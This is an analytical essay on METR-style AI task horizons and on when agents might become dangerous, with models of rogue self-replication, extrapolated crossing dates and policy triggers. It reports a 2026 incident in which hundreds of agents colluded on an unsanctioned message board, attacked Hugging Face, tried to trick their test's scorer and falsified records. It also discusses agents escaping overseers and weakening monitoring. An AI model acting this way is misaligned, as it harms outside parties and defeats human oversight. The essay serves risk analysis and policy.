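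An agent that can copy itself needs a much shorter horizon. If it handles only 80% of the emergencies, a fifth of its copies disappear each week, but the number of copies stays constant if each surviving copy sets up a new one every four weeks. Handling 80% of four-hour emergencies requires a horizon of 16 hours.

Whether the danger horizon is closer to 16 hours or 300 depends mainly on whether investigators can use each captured copy to find the others. METR would presumably reject the lower figure, which is below its 20-hour floor. My invented emergencies may be too easy, but they show why component tests alone can't settle the danger horizon, because even if we knew exactly how well an agent performed on each component, we would still need to know how the defenders would react.

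### A research project of several months

AI research is harder to treat this way because few people record how long it takes. One exception is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of its most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed.

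Since May 2024, the contestants have made training 33 times faster through 82 successive records. That equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, the whole effort comes to about 5,600 hours, or nearly three work-years, an average of about 68 hours per record. Each contributor could start from the previous record's published code, so no one had to carry the project from beginning to end. By the fourth step of the method, the danger horizon for work of this kind is therefore closer to two weeks than to three years.

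METR also had six AI models attempt the contest as it stood in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. At the human rate, that is 16 to 24 hours of work, or between a quarter and a third of an average step.

The speedrun is unusually easy to split because the goal never changes and anyone can check an improvement in minutes. In most research, someone has to decide what is worth trying and then wait a long time to find out whether they were right. Developers have improved their models at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, and Newsroom America points out that this is harder when success takes a long time to confirm, as it does with a new research direction. So the part of a research project that nobody can split may also be the part that AI systems are slowest to learn.

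OpenAI estimates that agents succeed without help at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each type and the results were independent, an unaided agent would complete all three about 7% of the time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

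In practice, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully between January and July 2026 needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Indian Express reports that METR found something similar at Anthropic, where researchers remain in control and much of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant.

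The first step therefore has to state whether people are helping. If the outcome is a large acceleration of AI research, people can keep track of the months-long project while agents do the pieces, so the agents' horizon only has to be as long as the pieces. If the outcome is research that continues without people, the agents have to manage the whole project. A researcher who works full-time on one problem for three months spends about 500 hours on it. To succeed at a project of that length 80% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, or one work-year. That matches Kokotajlo's revised figure for an automated coder, but the match is weak support for either number because assuming a six-month project would have given two work-years.

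| Human work | Typical projects | What it might enable | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (8 hours) | Developing an app, running an experiment | Parts of an intrusion, dealing with threats to a running copy | Fairly strong: METR has timed people on tasks of this length |
| Week (40 hours) | Taking over AISI's simulated company, setting up a robust language-model service | Attacks on companies, partial automation of AI research | Moderate: real attacks, but mostly estimated human times |
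| Month (167 hours) | Founding a startup, writing a large software application | Lasting replication, AI engineering with little supervision | Weak: inference from what people do in a month |
| Year (2,000 hours) | Almost anything one expert can do | An automated coder, research without people | Very weak: forecasters' judgement |

The table gives the length of the work itself. Outcomes that require high reliability move down the table, and those that need only one success in many attempts move up.

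### Insiders and newcomers

Records of past projects usually tell us how long the work took people who knew it well, so we have to convert them to METR's scale for newcomers. The 5- to 18-fold ratio between contractors and maintainers comes from only four repairs for which Kwa and colleagues give both times:

| Repair | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
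| Correcting a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 93 min |
| One half of a two-part problem | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Adding comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

The ratios vary a lot, but the differences are all between 64 and 93 minutes. The contractors seem to have needed a fixed extra period of a little over an hour to find their way around, rather than working at a fraction of the maintainers' speed. Four repairs are too few to establish that, and the contractor's solution to the statistical problem still needed changes before METR could use it. But whether the extra time is fixed or proportional matters a great deal for long projects.

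The three-month research project takes an insider 500 hours. If newcomers are 5 to 18 times slower throughout, it would take 2,500 to 9,000 hours on METR's scale. If they instead need a month to learn their way around and then work at an insider's speed, it would take about 670. The second assumption seems more plausible to me for a project this long, because a person who has worked on something for months is no longer a newcomer. It also fits METR's argument that an AI with a one-month horizon could acquire context on the job.

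But an AI may not learn the way a contractor does. The contractors often didn't know the tools METR used, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the code. Adding the comments took maintainers less than five minutes, yet GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 never managed it in about 30 runs. Those models are old now, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any single conversion from human hours to AI difficulty.

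### Calendar time, teams and missing measurements

A project that lasts three months may contain less than three months of work. Someone who spends ten hours a week on it works about 130 hours, less than one work-month, and the rest is waiting for experiments, deliveries or replies. Five people working full-time for three months put in 2,500 hours, but no single line of work can be longer than the 500 hours that one person had available. A project's duration therefore sets an upper limit on the longest part that can't be split between people, however large the team. That makes duration a safer starting point than total labour, as long as we subtract the waiting.

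Past projects are also a biased sample, because people mostly record the ones that succeeded. Failure can be common. METR's contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task, but when Kwa and colleagues evaluated them with the method used for AI models, the contractors' 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half. The researchers consider this artificially low, partly because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. Still, if half of all attempts at a month-long project fail, the time the successful ones took doesn't fully measure the project's difficulty.

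Better measurements would be expensive. The time people spent on tasks in the original METR study would cover only 15 attempts at a one-month task. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR already has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more often has to guess how long the very long ones take people.

Teams are a deeper problem than cost. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa calls speculation about the effects of horizons of months or years "fraught", because METR's tasks are self-contained and most months-long human projects require collaboration. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) observes that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people, and that their goals may change along the way. Ngo's framework also defines a "(t,n)-AGI", which beats any group of n people working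 together for time t, but nobody has a test for one.

It isn't clear which way this biases a danger horizon. People often form teams because no individual has all the necessary skills, and an AI with broad knowledge might not need a team. But agents that work together have to agree on plans and catch each other's mistakes.

Kwa gives the example of an AI with a three-year horizon, which might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or might be able to do the whole project alone. He thinks there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve going back and forth with a person. An AI that needs a manager's feedback may still be dangerous if it does research inside an AI company, but an agent that has escaped its overseers would have to work without that feedback.

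## One danger line or a rising scale of risk

A danger horizon of 167 or 2,000 hours suggests that AI systems are safe until their task horizon reaches that length and dangerous afterwards. If so, the date they reach it is the one to plan around. If risk instead rises with every doubling of the task horizon, some of the harm comes long before that date, which marks only when the risk reaches a level that somebody judged too great.

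### The argument for a critical point

The argument for a real danger line has three premises. First, some processes can sustain themselves, since an escaped copy of a model can set up further copies, and a research gain can speed up the search for the next one. Second, such a process grows if each round produces more than the one before, and dies out if each round produces less. Third, a longer task horizon increases what each round produces. If all three hold, there is a horizon at which the process starts to grow instead of dying out, and a small gain in ability near that point has a very large effect.

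Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number R, the average number of people that one infected person infects. For rogue replication, R is the number of new copies that a copy sets up before someone shuts it down. Take the invented case from the discussion of self-replication, in which a copy faces one four-hour emergency a week. A copy that handles a share p of its emergencies survives p/(1 − p) weeks on average. On the simplified curve p = h/(h + t), that equals h/t. If each surviving copy sets up r new ones a week, then

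R = r × h / t

With one new copy every four weeks, r is 1/4 and R is h/16, so the critical horizon is 16 hours. If 100 copies escape, the expected number after a year is three or four with a 12-hour horizon, 100 with a 16-hour horizon, and more than 800 with a 20-hour horizon. Going from 12 hours to 20 takes about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months if horizons double every four months.

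This model does have a danger line, but its position depends on the defences as well as the agent. If investigators cause two emergencies a week instead of one, the critical horizon rises from 16 hours to 34. The same agent can therefore be dangerous under careless defences and safe under better ones.

Risk also rises gradually once the line is crossed. If a copy sets up at most one other in a week, the chance that a single escaped copy founds a lasting population is 1 − 1/R. That chance is zero for horizons up to 16 hours, 20% at 20 hours, 50% at 32 hours and 84% at 100 hours.

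Research feedback has the same structure. If each 1% gain leads to a further gain of k%, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the original gain as long as k is below 1. A k of 0.5 doubles every gain, a k of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and at 1 or above the gains continue until something else runs out. The roughly doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could come from a k of 0.5 or from the early part of a runaway process, so the pace alone doesn't show whether Anthropic's k is below 1.

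### The argument for a rising scale

The opposing argument also has three premises: an agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, agents make many attempts, and harms come in many sizes. Together they imply that agents with horizons well below any proposed danger horizon will sometimes succeed at harmful projects, and that the expected harm grows steadily as horizons lengthen.

Some evidence from real work supports the first premise. In OpenAI's estimates for October 2026, success was 46% on research tasks of one length and 35% on tasks twice as long. The corresponding estimates for March were 23% and 13%. Neither pair of estimates shows a length at which success collapses.

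The month-long project is a harder test. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR considered its tests able to measure reliably in May 2026, and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. These two values fix the slope of the logistic curve at b = 1.386 / log₂(16/3.1) = 0.585. A work-month of 167 hours is log₂(167/16) = 3.38 doublings above the 50% horizon, so

p(167 hours) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.585 × 3.38)) ≈ 0.12

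An agent with a two-day horizon would therefore complete about one month-long project in eight.

This 12% is extrapolated well beyond the data behind the two horizons. The longest tasks in METR's suite at the time took about thirty hours, less than a fifth of a work-month, and the slope comes mostly from much shorter ones. METR added much longer tasks only in November 2026. The horizon itself is also uncertain. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee points out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. With the slope above, the two ends of that interval imply 5% and 31% success on a month-long project.

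A different curve changes the answer far more. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the work would take a human. The chance of success would then decay exponentially, with the 50% horizon as its half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of completing it. Ord finds that this fits the data of Kwa and colleagues about as well as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. A month of work is 10.4 half-lives for the 16-hour agent, which leaves a 0.07% chance of success.

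The table shows how both curves change as horizons grow, assuming for the logistic curve that the 80% horizon stays at about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| 50% horizon | Success on a work-month, logistic curve | Success on a work-month, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 7% | practically 0 |
| 16 hours | 12% | 0.07% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 3% |
| 64 hours | 31% | 16% |
| 128 hours | 44% | 40% |

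No doubling adds more than 15 percentage points on the logistic curve, but on Ord's the chance goes from negligible to 40% in three doublings, or one year at a four-month doubling time. Someone who believed Ord's curve could reasonably call that rise a threshold, even though the curve is smooth.

Which projects look most dangerous also depends on the choice of curve. Suppose a successful day-long project does one unit of harm, a week-long one 10 units and a month-long one 100. For the 16-hour agent, the logistic curve gives expected harms per attempt of 0.6, 3.2 and 12, so month-long projects are the biggest concern. Ord's curve gives 0.7, 1.8 and 0.07, which makes week-long projects the biggest concern and month-long ones negligible for now.

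The limited evidence favours the flatter curve. Ord's formula would put the example agent's 80% horizon at just over five hours, not three. His squaring rule would also cut OpenAI's 46% success rate to 21% on tasks twice as long, well below OpenAI's estimate of 35%. But Ord notes that mixing tasks with different failure rates flattens the average curve, even if the rate is constant within each task. In that case, the 12% success rate on month-long projects would be an average across a few that suit the agent and many that it has almost no chance of completing.

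Ord takes the constant failure rate as a hint that agents recover poorly from their own mistakes. People seem to recover better. In METR's data, they had about a 50% chance of success on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give about 0.4% by Ord's squaring rule (he writes 6.25%). An agent that learned to recover as people do could improve greatly on month-long projects while its 50% horizon rose only modestly.

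### Why many attempts are not many chances

Attempts at the same task are far from independent, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results showed. Agents running the same model share its weaknesses, so a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. Repeated attempts therefore raise the odds less than they would if each were independent, in which case a 12% chance of success would become a 72% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and near certainty in a hundred.

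In the extreme case, the agent always completes 12% of month-long projects and never completes the rest. A hundred attempts at one project still have only a 12% chance of producing a success, while one attempt at each of a hundred projects yields 12 successes on average. Many attempts therefore add most to the danger when there are many targets and success against any one of them is enough, but add little when one particular project must succeed, such as defeating the security of one well-run laboratory.

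Failed attempts can also alert defenders. METR's figures don't account for this because, as Witkin notes, mistakes carry a penalty in very few of its tasks. The continuum argument is therefore strongest for crimes that agents can repeat against strangers, and weaker for a takeover that has to stay hidden until it is complete.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began inside a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, but the agents set up an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

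Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that hundreds of agents obtained data from Hugging Face and tried to get deeper access. Their most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Within hours they had found a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed the scorer would fail them for using it. An unreleased internal model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

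The agents' horizon was probably well short of a work-month, since Faisal relays an estimate of only about a working week for November's best models. As the continuum argument implies, agents can therefore do real harm to an outside company without a month-long horizon.

The attack also exposed a limit of METR's horizon, which describes a single agent and so reveals little about what 700 of them can do by dividing up a project and handing on the results. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the agents' projects outlasted the individual agents. One agent passed its research to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the group. In her earlier post, Cotra had wondered whether time horizons start to break down as a concept once tasks take several weeks of full-time work.

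The attack also gives slight support to the critical-point argument. Some of the same agents had set up another message board five hours earlier, but it never grew as much. The later one drew more than 50 agents within hours and eventually carried over 70,000 messages and files. This resembles a process with R a little above 1, where most beginnings die out and a few grow very large, although two boards are far too few to establish it. The attack spread through cooperation between agents rather than through agents copying themselves. OpenAI had decided how many agents to run, and the swarm did not have to find money or computers to keep going. The attack therefore doesn't show whether replication outside a company has a critical point, or where it might be.

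Cotra thinks the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She describes it as larger in scale and more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive than the cheating of six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers. These are mostly differences in what agents tried to do, which a time horizon doesn't measure. She expects that agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months of her August post. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring, which would make further recruitment easier. So although she describes takeover as a distance already partly covered, her route to it depends on a self-reinforcing process.

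Her percentage is an impression, and the investigation also found reasons for caution. The agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and when they falsified records of their own actions, the falsifications the investigators saw were easy to notice. Mother Jones reports that even people who fear an AI takeover mostly expect such extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months. However, the investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach. OpenAI published its own findings the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but Wijk and colleagues had not seen them beforehand and did not check them.

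The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender draw a different conclusion from Cotra's. Their essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), argues that the hacking incidents of summer 2026 were essentially security failures, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They are right that OpenAI ran the test and was responsible for containing it. But the agents' abilities also mattered, because a much weaker agent could not have exploited the same gaps. In the replication model, weak defences and a longer horizon can each raise R above 1.

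### A line in a rule

Whether a rule should set a limit is a policy question, separate from the factual question of whether risk jumps at some point. The danger from drinking and driving rises gradually with blood alcohol, but the law sets a limit because drivers need to know what is forbidden and the police need something to measure. A limit on AI task horizons could be useful for the same reasons, even if nothing special happened at the chosen number of hours.

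Conversely, a real critical point would be a bad trigger. Nobody knows where it is, and a company that waited until it got there would be building its defences while the process was already growing. The trigger has to come earlier, by at least as long as the response takes.

Such a rule is usually an if-then commitment. A developer promises that if a model gains a certain ability, certain safeguards will be in place, or development or release will stop until they are. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on this, because it gives a plan to those who expect it next year and requires little of those who expect it in thirty years. The developer also decides what to do before a finished model and a waiting market make stopping expensive.

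Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration is a current example. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time AI helps it make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.) Work on such measures must begin before the threshold is reached. If they took a year and horizons doubled every four months, a company with a danger horizon of 160 hours would have to start when horizons reached 20 hours.

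One objection to if-then commitments is that it can be hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. It was unclear for months, for example, whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Another is that a company can rewrite a voluntary promise, and is most tempted to when keeping it would hurt the company. A law or an outside body with the power to enforce the commitment would help with the second problem but not the first. People may also treat everything below the line as safe. The July attack is a good argument against that, since an agent can do serious damage without meeting anyone's definition of a tenfold research speed-up or a self-sustaining population of copies.

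Graded triggers partly address this by attaching milder duties to lower levels. Under a hypothetical scheme, a company might have to submit to outside review at a 50% horizon of 20 hours, record and monitor everything its agents do at 40, protect its models against theft by well-funded attackers at 80, and stop until outsiders approve its safeguards at 160. Suppose its measurements are too low by a factor of four. When the true horizon reaches 160 hours, the company believes it is at 40 and has the first two measures in place, whereas with a single trigger at 160 it would have none.

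Imprecise measurement can make it unclear which step an agent has reached, however. An agent with an interval from 5 to 66 hours might be below the first step or past the second, so the rule has to specify whether the middle or the upper end of the interval counts. Using the upper end is safer, but it would impose duties on some models that don't need them, and companies could reasonably object to duties that result from a tester's lack of long tasks. Even so, graded triggers fit the evidence better than a single one. The duties at the early steps are light enough to make false alarms tolerable, and those steps cover the range in which agents have already caused harm.

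Periodic risk reports don't need a capability trigger. In 2025 METR planned regular assessments of loss-of-control risk for each AI company as a whole. These would draw on real-world effects, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation and information from the companies. After trying this approach, METR called it "much more promising" for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at its public release. The July attack supports that view, because a check at release would have missed a model that OpenAI had never released.

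However, a report doesn't oblige anyone to act on its findings, and it can be slow. METR (2026) didn't publish its review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report until May. METR still expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed. But the whole attack on Hugging Face took place within a single week of July, so even monthly reports could have missed it until it was over.

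The obvious remedy is to have incidents trigger reports too. Greenblatt notes OpenAI's statement that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If OpenAI had noticed the first board at the time, a duty to report it would have given outsiders about two months' warning of the behaviour behind the July attack, whatever the agents' time horizon.

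## Extrapolating from a horizon to a date

Triggers at 20, 40 or 160 hours are easier to plan for if people can estimate when agents will reach each level. If horizons keep doubling every D months, the best current horizon h and the danger horizon H give the answer:

months to crossing = D × log₂(H / h)

The same formula gives the doubling time, D, when two horizons and their dates are known. Lee lists a horizon of 40 minutes for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is an 18-fold increase, or 4.2 doublings, in 14 months, so each doubling took 3.4 months. But David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy," and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Each doubling took 4.8 months if the true value was 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it was 66.

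METR reduces the problem by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of many models' horizons against their release dates, so the result doesn't depend on any single model. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which still depends heavily on which years the line covers.

### Choosing a doubling time

| Fit | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
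| METR, January 2026 | Full series from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute | Recent models | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| METR, November 2026, as relayed by Faisal | Recent models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the original measurements with the larger suite of 228 tasks, but kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. The combined series had a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the original measurements over the same period. The long-run trend therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which tasks METR uses. It depends far more on the starting year, since leaving out the models from before 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

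One reason to fit the trend only to recent models is that training has changed. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in late 2024, and since then developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If that raised the pace for good, models from 2019 are of little use for predicting 2027. But a short window contains few models, and the newest ones, which most affect where the fitted line ends, have the widest error bars.

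Estimates of the doubling time from short windows have varied. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, against 210 historically, and concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Five months later, METR's fit to all the data since 2024 gave 89 days, shorter than either of his figures. The two estimates use different tasks and models, and a gap that large is a reason not to treat any short-window fit as accurate to within a week.

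METR's original report mainly found one doubling every seven months, though some press accounts give four, which makes the later figures look like a small change. According to the post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the report also mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points for it. The post treats the January data as confirmation of the speed-up, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly.

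Tenfold growth a year is the same as a doubling every 3.6 months. According to Faisal, The Information reported the same rate for METR's November 2026 update. If that is right, the predicted slowdown had not begun by then, though the forecast covers another year.

All these fits assume exponential growth. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of levelling off, and until it does, tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. Growth could also speed up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year if AI's acceleration of research compounds. The dates below assume that growth neither levels off nor speeds up.

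### METR's November 2026 reading

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that frontier models could fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" and says the method needs longer tasks to keep working. In March, METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and estimated its horizon at roughly 16 hours. The newsletter *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. Locating the midpoint of a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and Mythos Preview failed few tasks. So 16 hours is a convenient starting point for a calculation, but the true horizon could have been much longer.

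The reported horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's 20 November update, which added much longer tasks. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, so September is the date to use for this horizon.

Two rough checks support it, though neither is independent of METR. Going from o1's 40 minutes to 40 hours takes 5.9 doublings, and the two models are 21 months apart, which gives 3.6 months per doubling, but this calculation uses the reading it is meant to check. Naam also reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based his estimate on Anthropic's index of its models' general capabilities, which people can convert into hours only because METR has measured the horizons of some models on the index.

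METR's figures for how long tasks take people are probably the weakest part of the new reading, since METR often has to guess them for very long tasks. An error in these figures changes both the current horizon and the doubling time, and both affect the crossing date. If the new tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, Astra's horizon is 20 hours, the doubling time since o1 is 4.3 months, and agents reach a work-month in October 2027. If the tasks take twice as long, the horizon is 80 hours, the doubling time is 3.0 months, and agents reach a work-month in December 2026. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in the update's title, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

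The new tasks that call for judgement don't give a doubling time. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing a new AI evaluation, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". That is progress, but the difference between two verbal grades can't be converted into a number of doublings. On another new task, scoring philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

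METR's test of Opus 5.5 before its release shows how the method is changing. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) describes ten business days of access and five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of rated conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Five hard tasks may answer that better than hundreds of short ones, but they are too few to place a model on a trend curve, so they are less useful for forecasting than for safety review.

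### Crossing dates

The table applies the formula to three possible danger horizons: a work-week, a work-month and a work-year. It uses two starting points, Mythos Preview in March 2026 and Astra in September.

| Starting point | Doubling time | 40 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 3.6 months | 5 months (August 2026) | 12 months (March 2027) | 25 months (April 2028) |
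| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | 9 months (December 2026) | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | Reached | 7 months (April 2027) | 20 months (May 2028) |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 7 months | Reached | 14 months (November 2027) | 40 months (end of 2029) |

At 3.6 months per doubling, the new starting point moves the later dates by only a month, because Astra arrived close to that trend. At seven months per doubling, it makes them about four months earlier. Someone using the slower trend in March would have expected a work-week horizon in December and would have had to revise that forecast. This is only mild evidence for the faster pace, because the 16-hour estimate was so uncertain.

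The doubling time matters more as the danger horizon gets longer. A doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 makes the work-month crossing seven months later and the work-year crossing about a year and a half later. METR's fitted doubling time of 89 days would bring the two crossings forward to March 2027 and January 2028. Today's horizon matters less. If Astra's horizon is 30 hours, the lower end of Todd's range, each crossing comes a month and a half later at the 3.6-month pace.

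These dates are all for 50% success. An 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter, which is 2 to 2.6 doublings. If the danger horizon for some outcome is a work-month at 80% success, then at the 3.6-month pace agents cross it seven to nine months after they reach a work-month at 50%, or around the turn of 2027 to 2028. But the gap can be much larger for a single model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. That gap is almost 11-fold and would take a year to close at the same pace.

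### How earlier extrapolations turned out

Some forecasts of METR's horizons have been too high and others too low. The seven-month trend, one doubling every 207 days, was too slow. At that rate, the best agents' horizons would have grown from about an hour in early 2025 to six or seven hours by September 2026 and 40 hours in early 2028. Astra reached 40 hours about a year and a half ahead of that schedule.

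Kwa and colleagues used more than the slow trend to forecast when agents could do month-long tasks. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of their paper, gives their range as 2027 to 2031. It is too early to score this forecast, but the later part of the range now looks unlikely. From 40 hours in September 2026, agents need two more doublings to reach a work-month, so they would get there in November 2027 even if the pace returned to seven months per doubling. They would reach it as late as mid-2029 only if each doubling took about 16 months, more than twice the historical average.

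Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt recalls that there were reasonably good arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Agents passed 8 hours about six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the pace by more. Naam notes that its chart had AI completing software tasks of several months by late 2026. If "several months" means at least two work-months, agents with a 40-hour horizon are three doublings short, or about 11 months behind the scenario at the current pace. The scenario's forecasts have since been revised.

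In November 2025, METR projected a worst case in which OpenAI's agents would reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Getting there from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have required the horizon to double roughly every two months. At the beginning of April, every OpenAI model on METR's chart was below that maximum. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led the chart at 12 hours, and the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was at about six.

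But Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already passed 13 hours 25 minutes in March, if its central estimate is right. This doesn't count as an error by METR, which was assessing OpenAI's models, had good reason to project from them, and made no claim about Anthropic. However, someone who wants to know when the first dangerous agent will exist anywhere has to project from the best models of all developers. The difference was already visible in December 2025, when METR published a horizon for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 that was nearly twice that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although the two models were released in the same month.

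Ajeya Cotra works at METR and knows the data well, so her forecasts are a good test of expert judgement. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Reaching that from Opus 4.5's horizon required a doubling every five and a half months, a rate between METR's slow and fast fits. She withdrew the forecast in March. Agents had done better in February than a naive reading of their horizons suggested, and she no longer found it plausible that after ten more months they would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

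Interpolating between Mythos Preview and Astra suggests that the horizon crossed 24 hours in about June 2026, half a year before the date she originally forecast. Her new guess may turn out slightly high. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 40 hours in September becomes about 85 hours by the end of December and passes 100 in late January. That would still be a much smaller error than her first. She made the second forecast after looking at what agents had done on real projects, and for a while that seems to have been a better guide than the chart.

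In several of these cases the error was about half the length of the forecast. The seven-month trend put the work-week three years away when it was a year and a half away, and Cotra predicted that a 24-hour horizon would take 12 months when it took five or six. *AI 2027* was off by a similar proportion in the other direction. These are too few cases for proper statistics, and people remember striking misses better than accurate forecasts. Still, if errors of this size are normal, the April 2027 date for a work-month could be wrong by about four months either way, and the May 2028 date for a work-year by about ten.

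### Growth on real research work

Naam's objection to benchmark horizons applies to all these forecasts, and he adds that the gap between the benchmark and real work is growing. Using data from inside the companies, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. A constant 33-fold gap would delay the crossing dates by five doublings, or 18 months at the 3.6-month pace, and a growing gap would delay them further.

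The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October 2026 make it possible to test this. They cover tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. If the tasks in each band are treated as having the length at its geometric middle, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's logistic curve can be drawn through the two points for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
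| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

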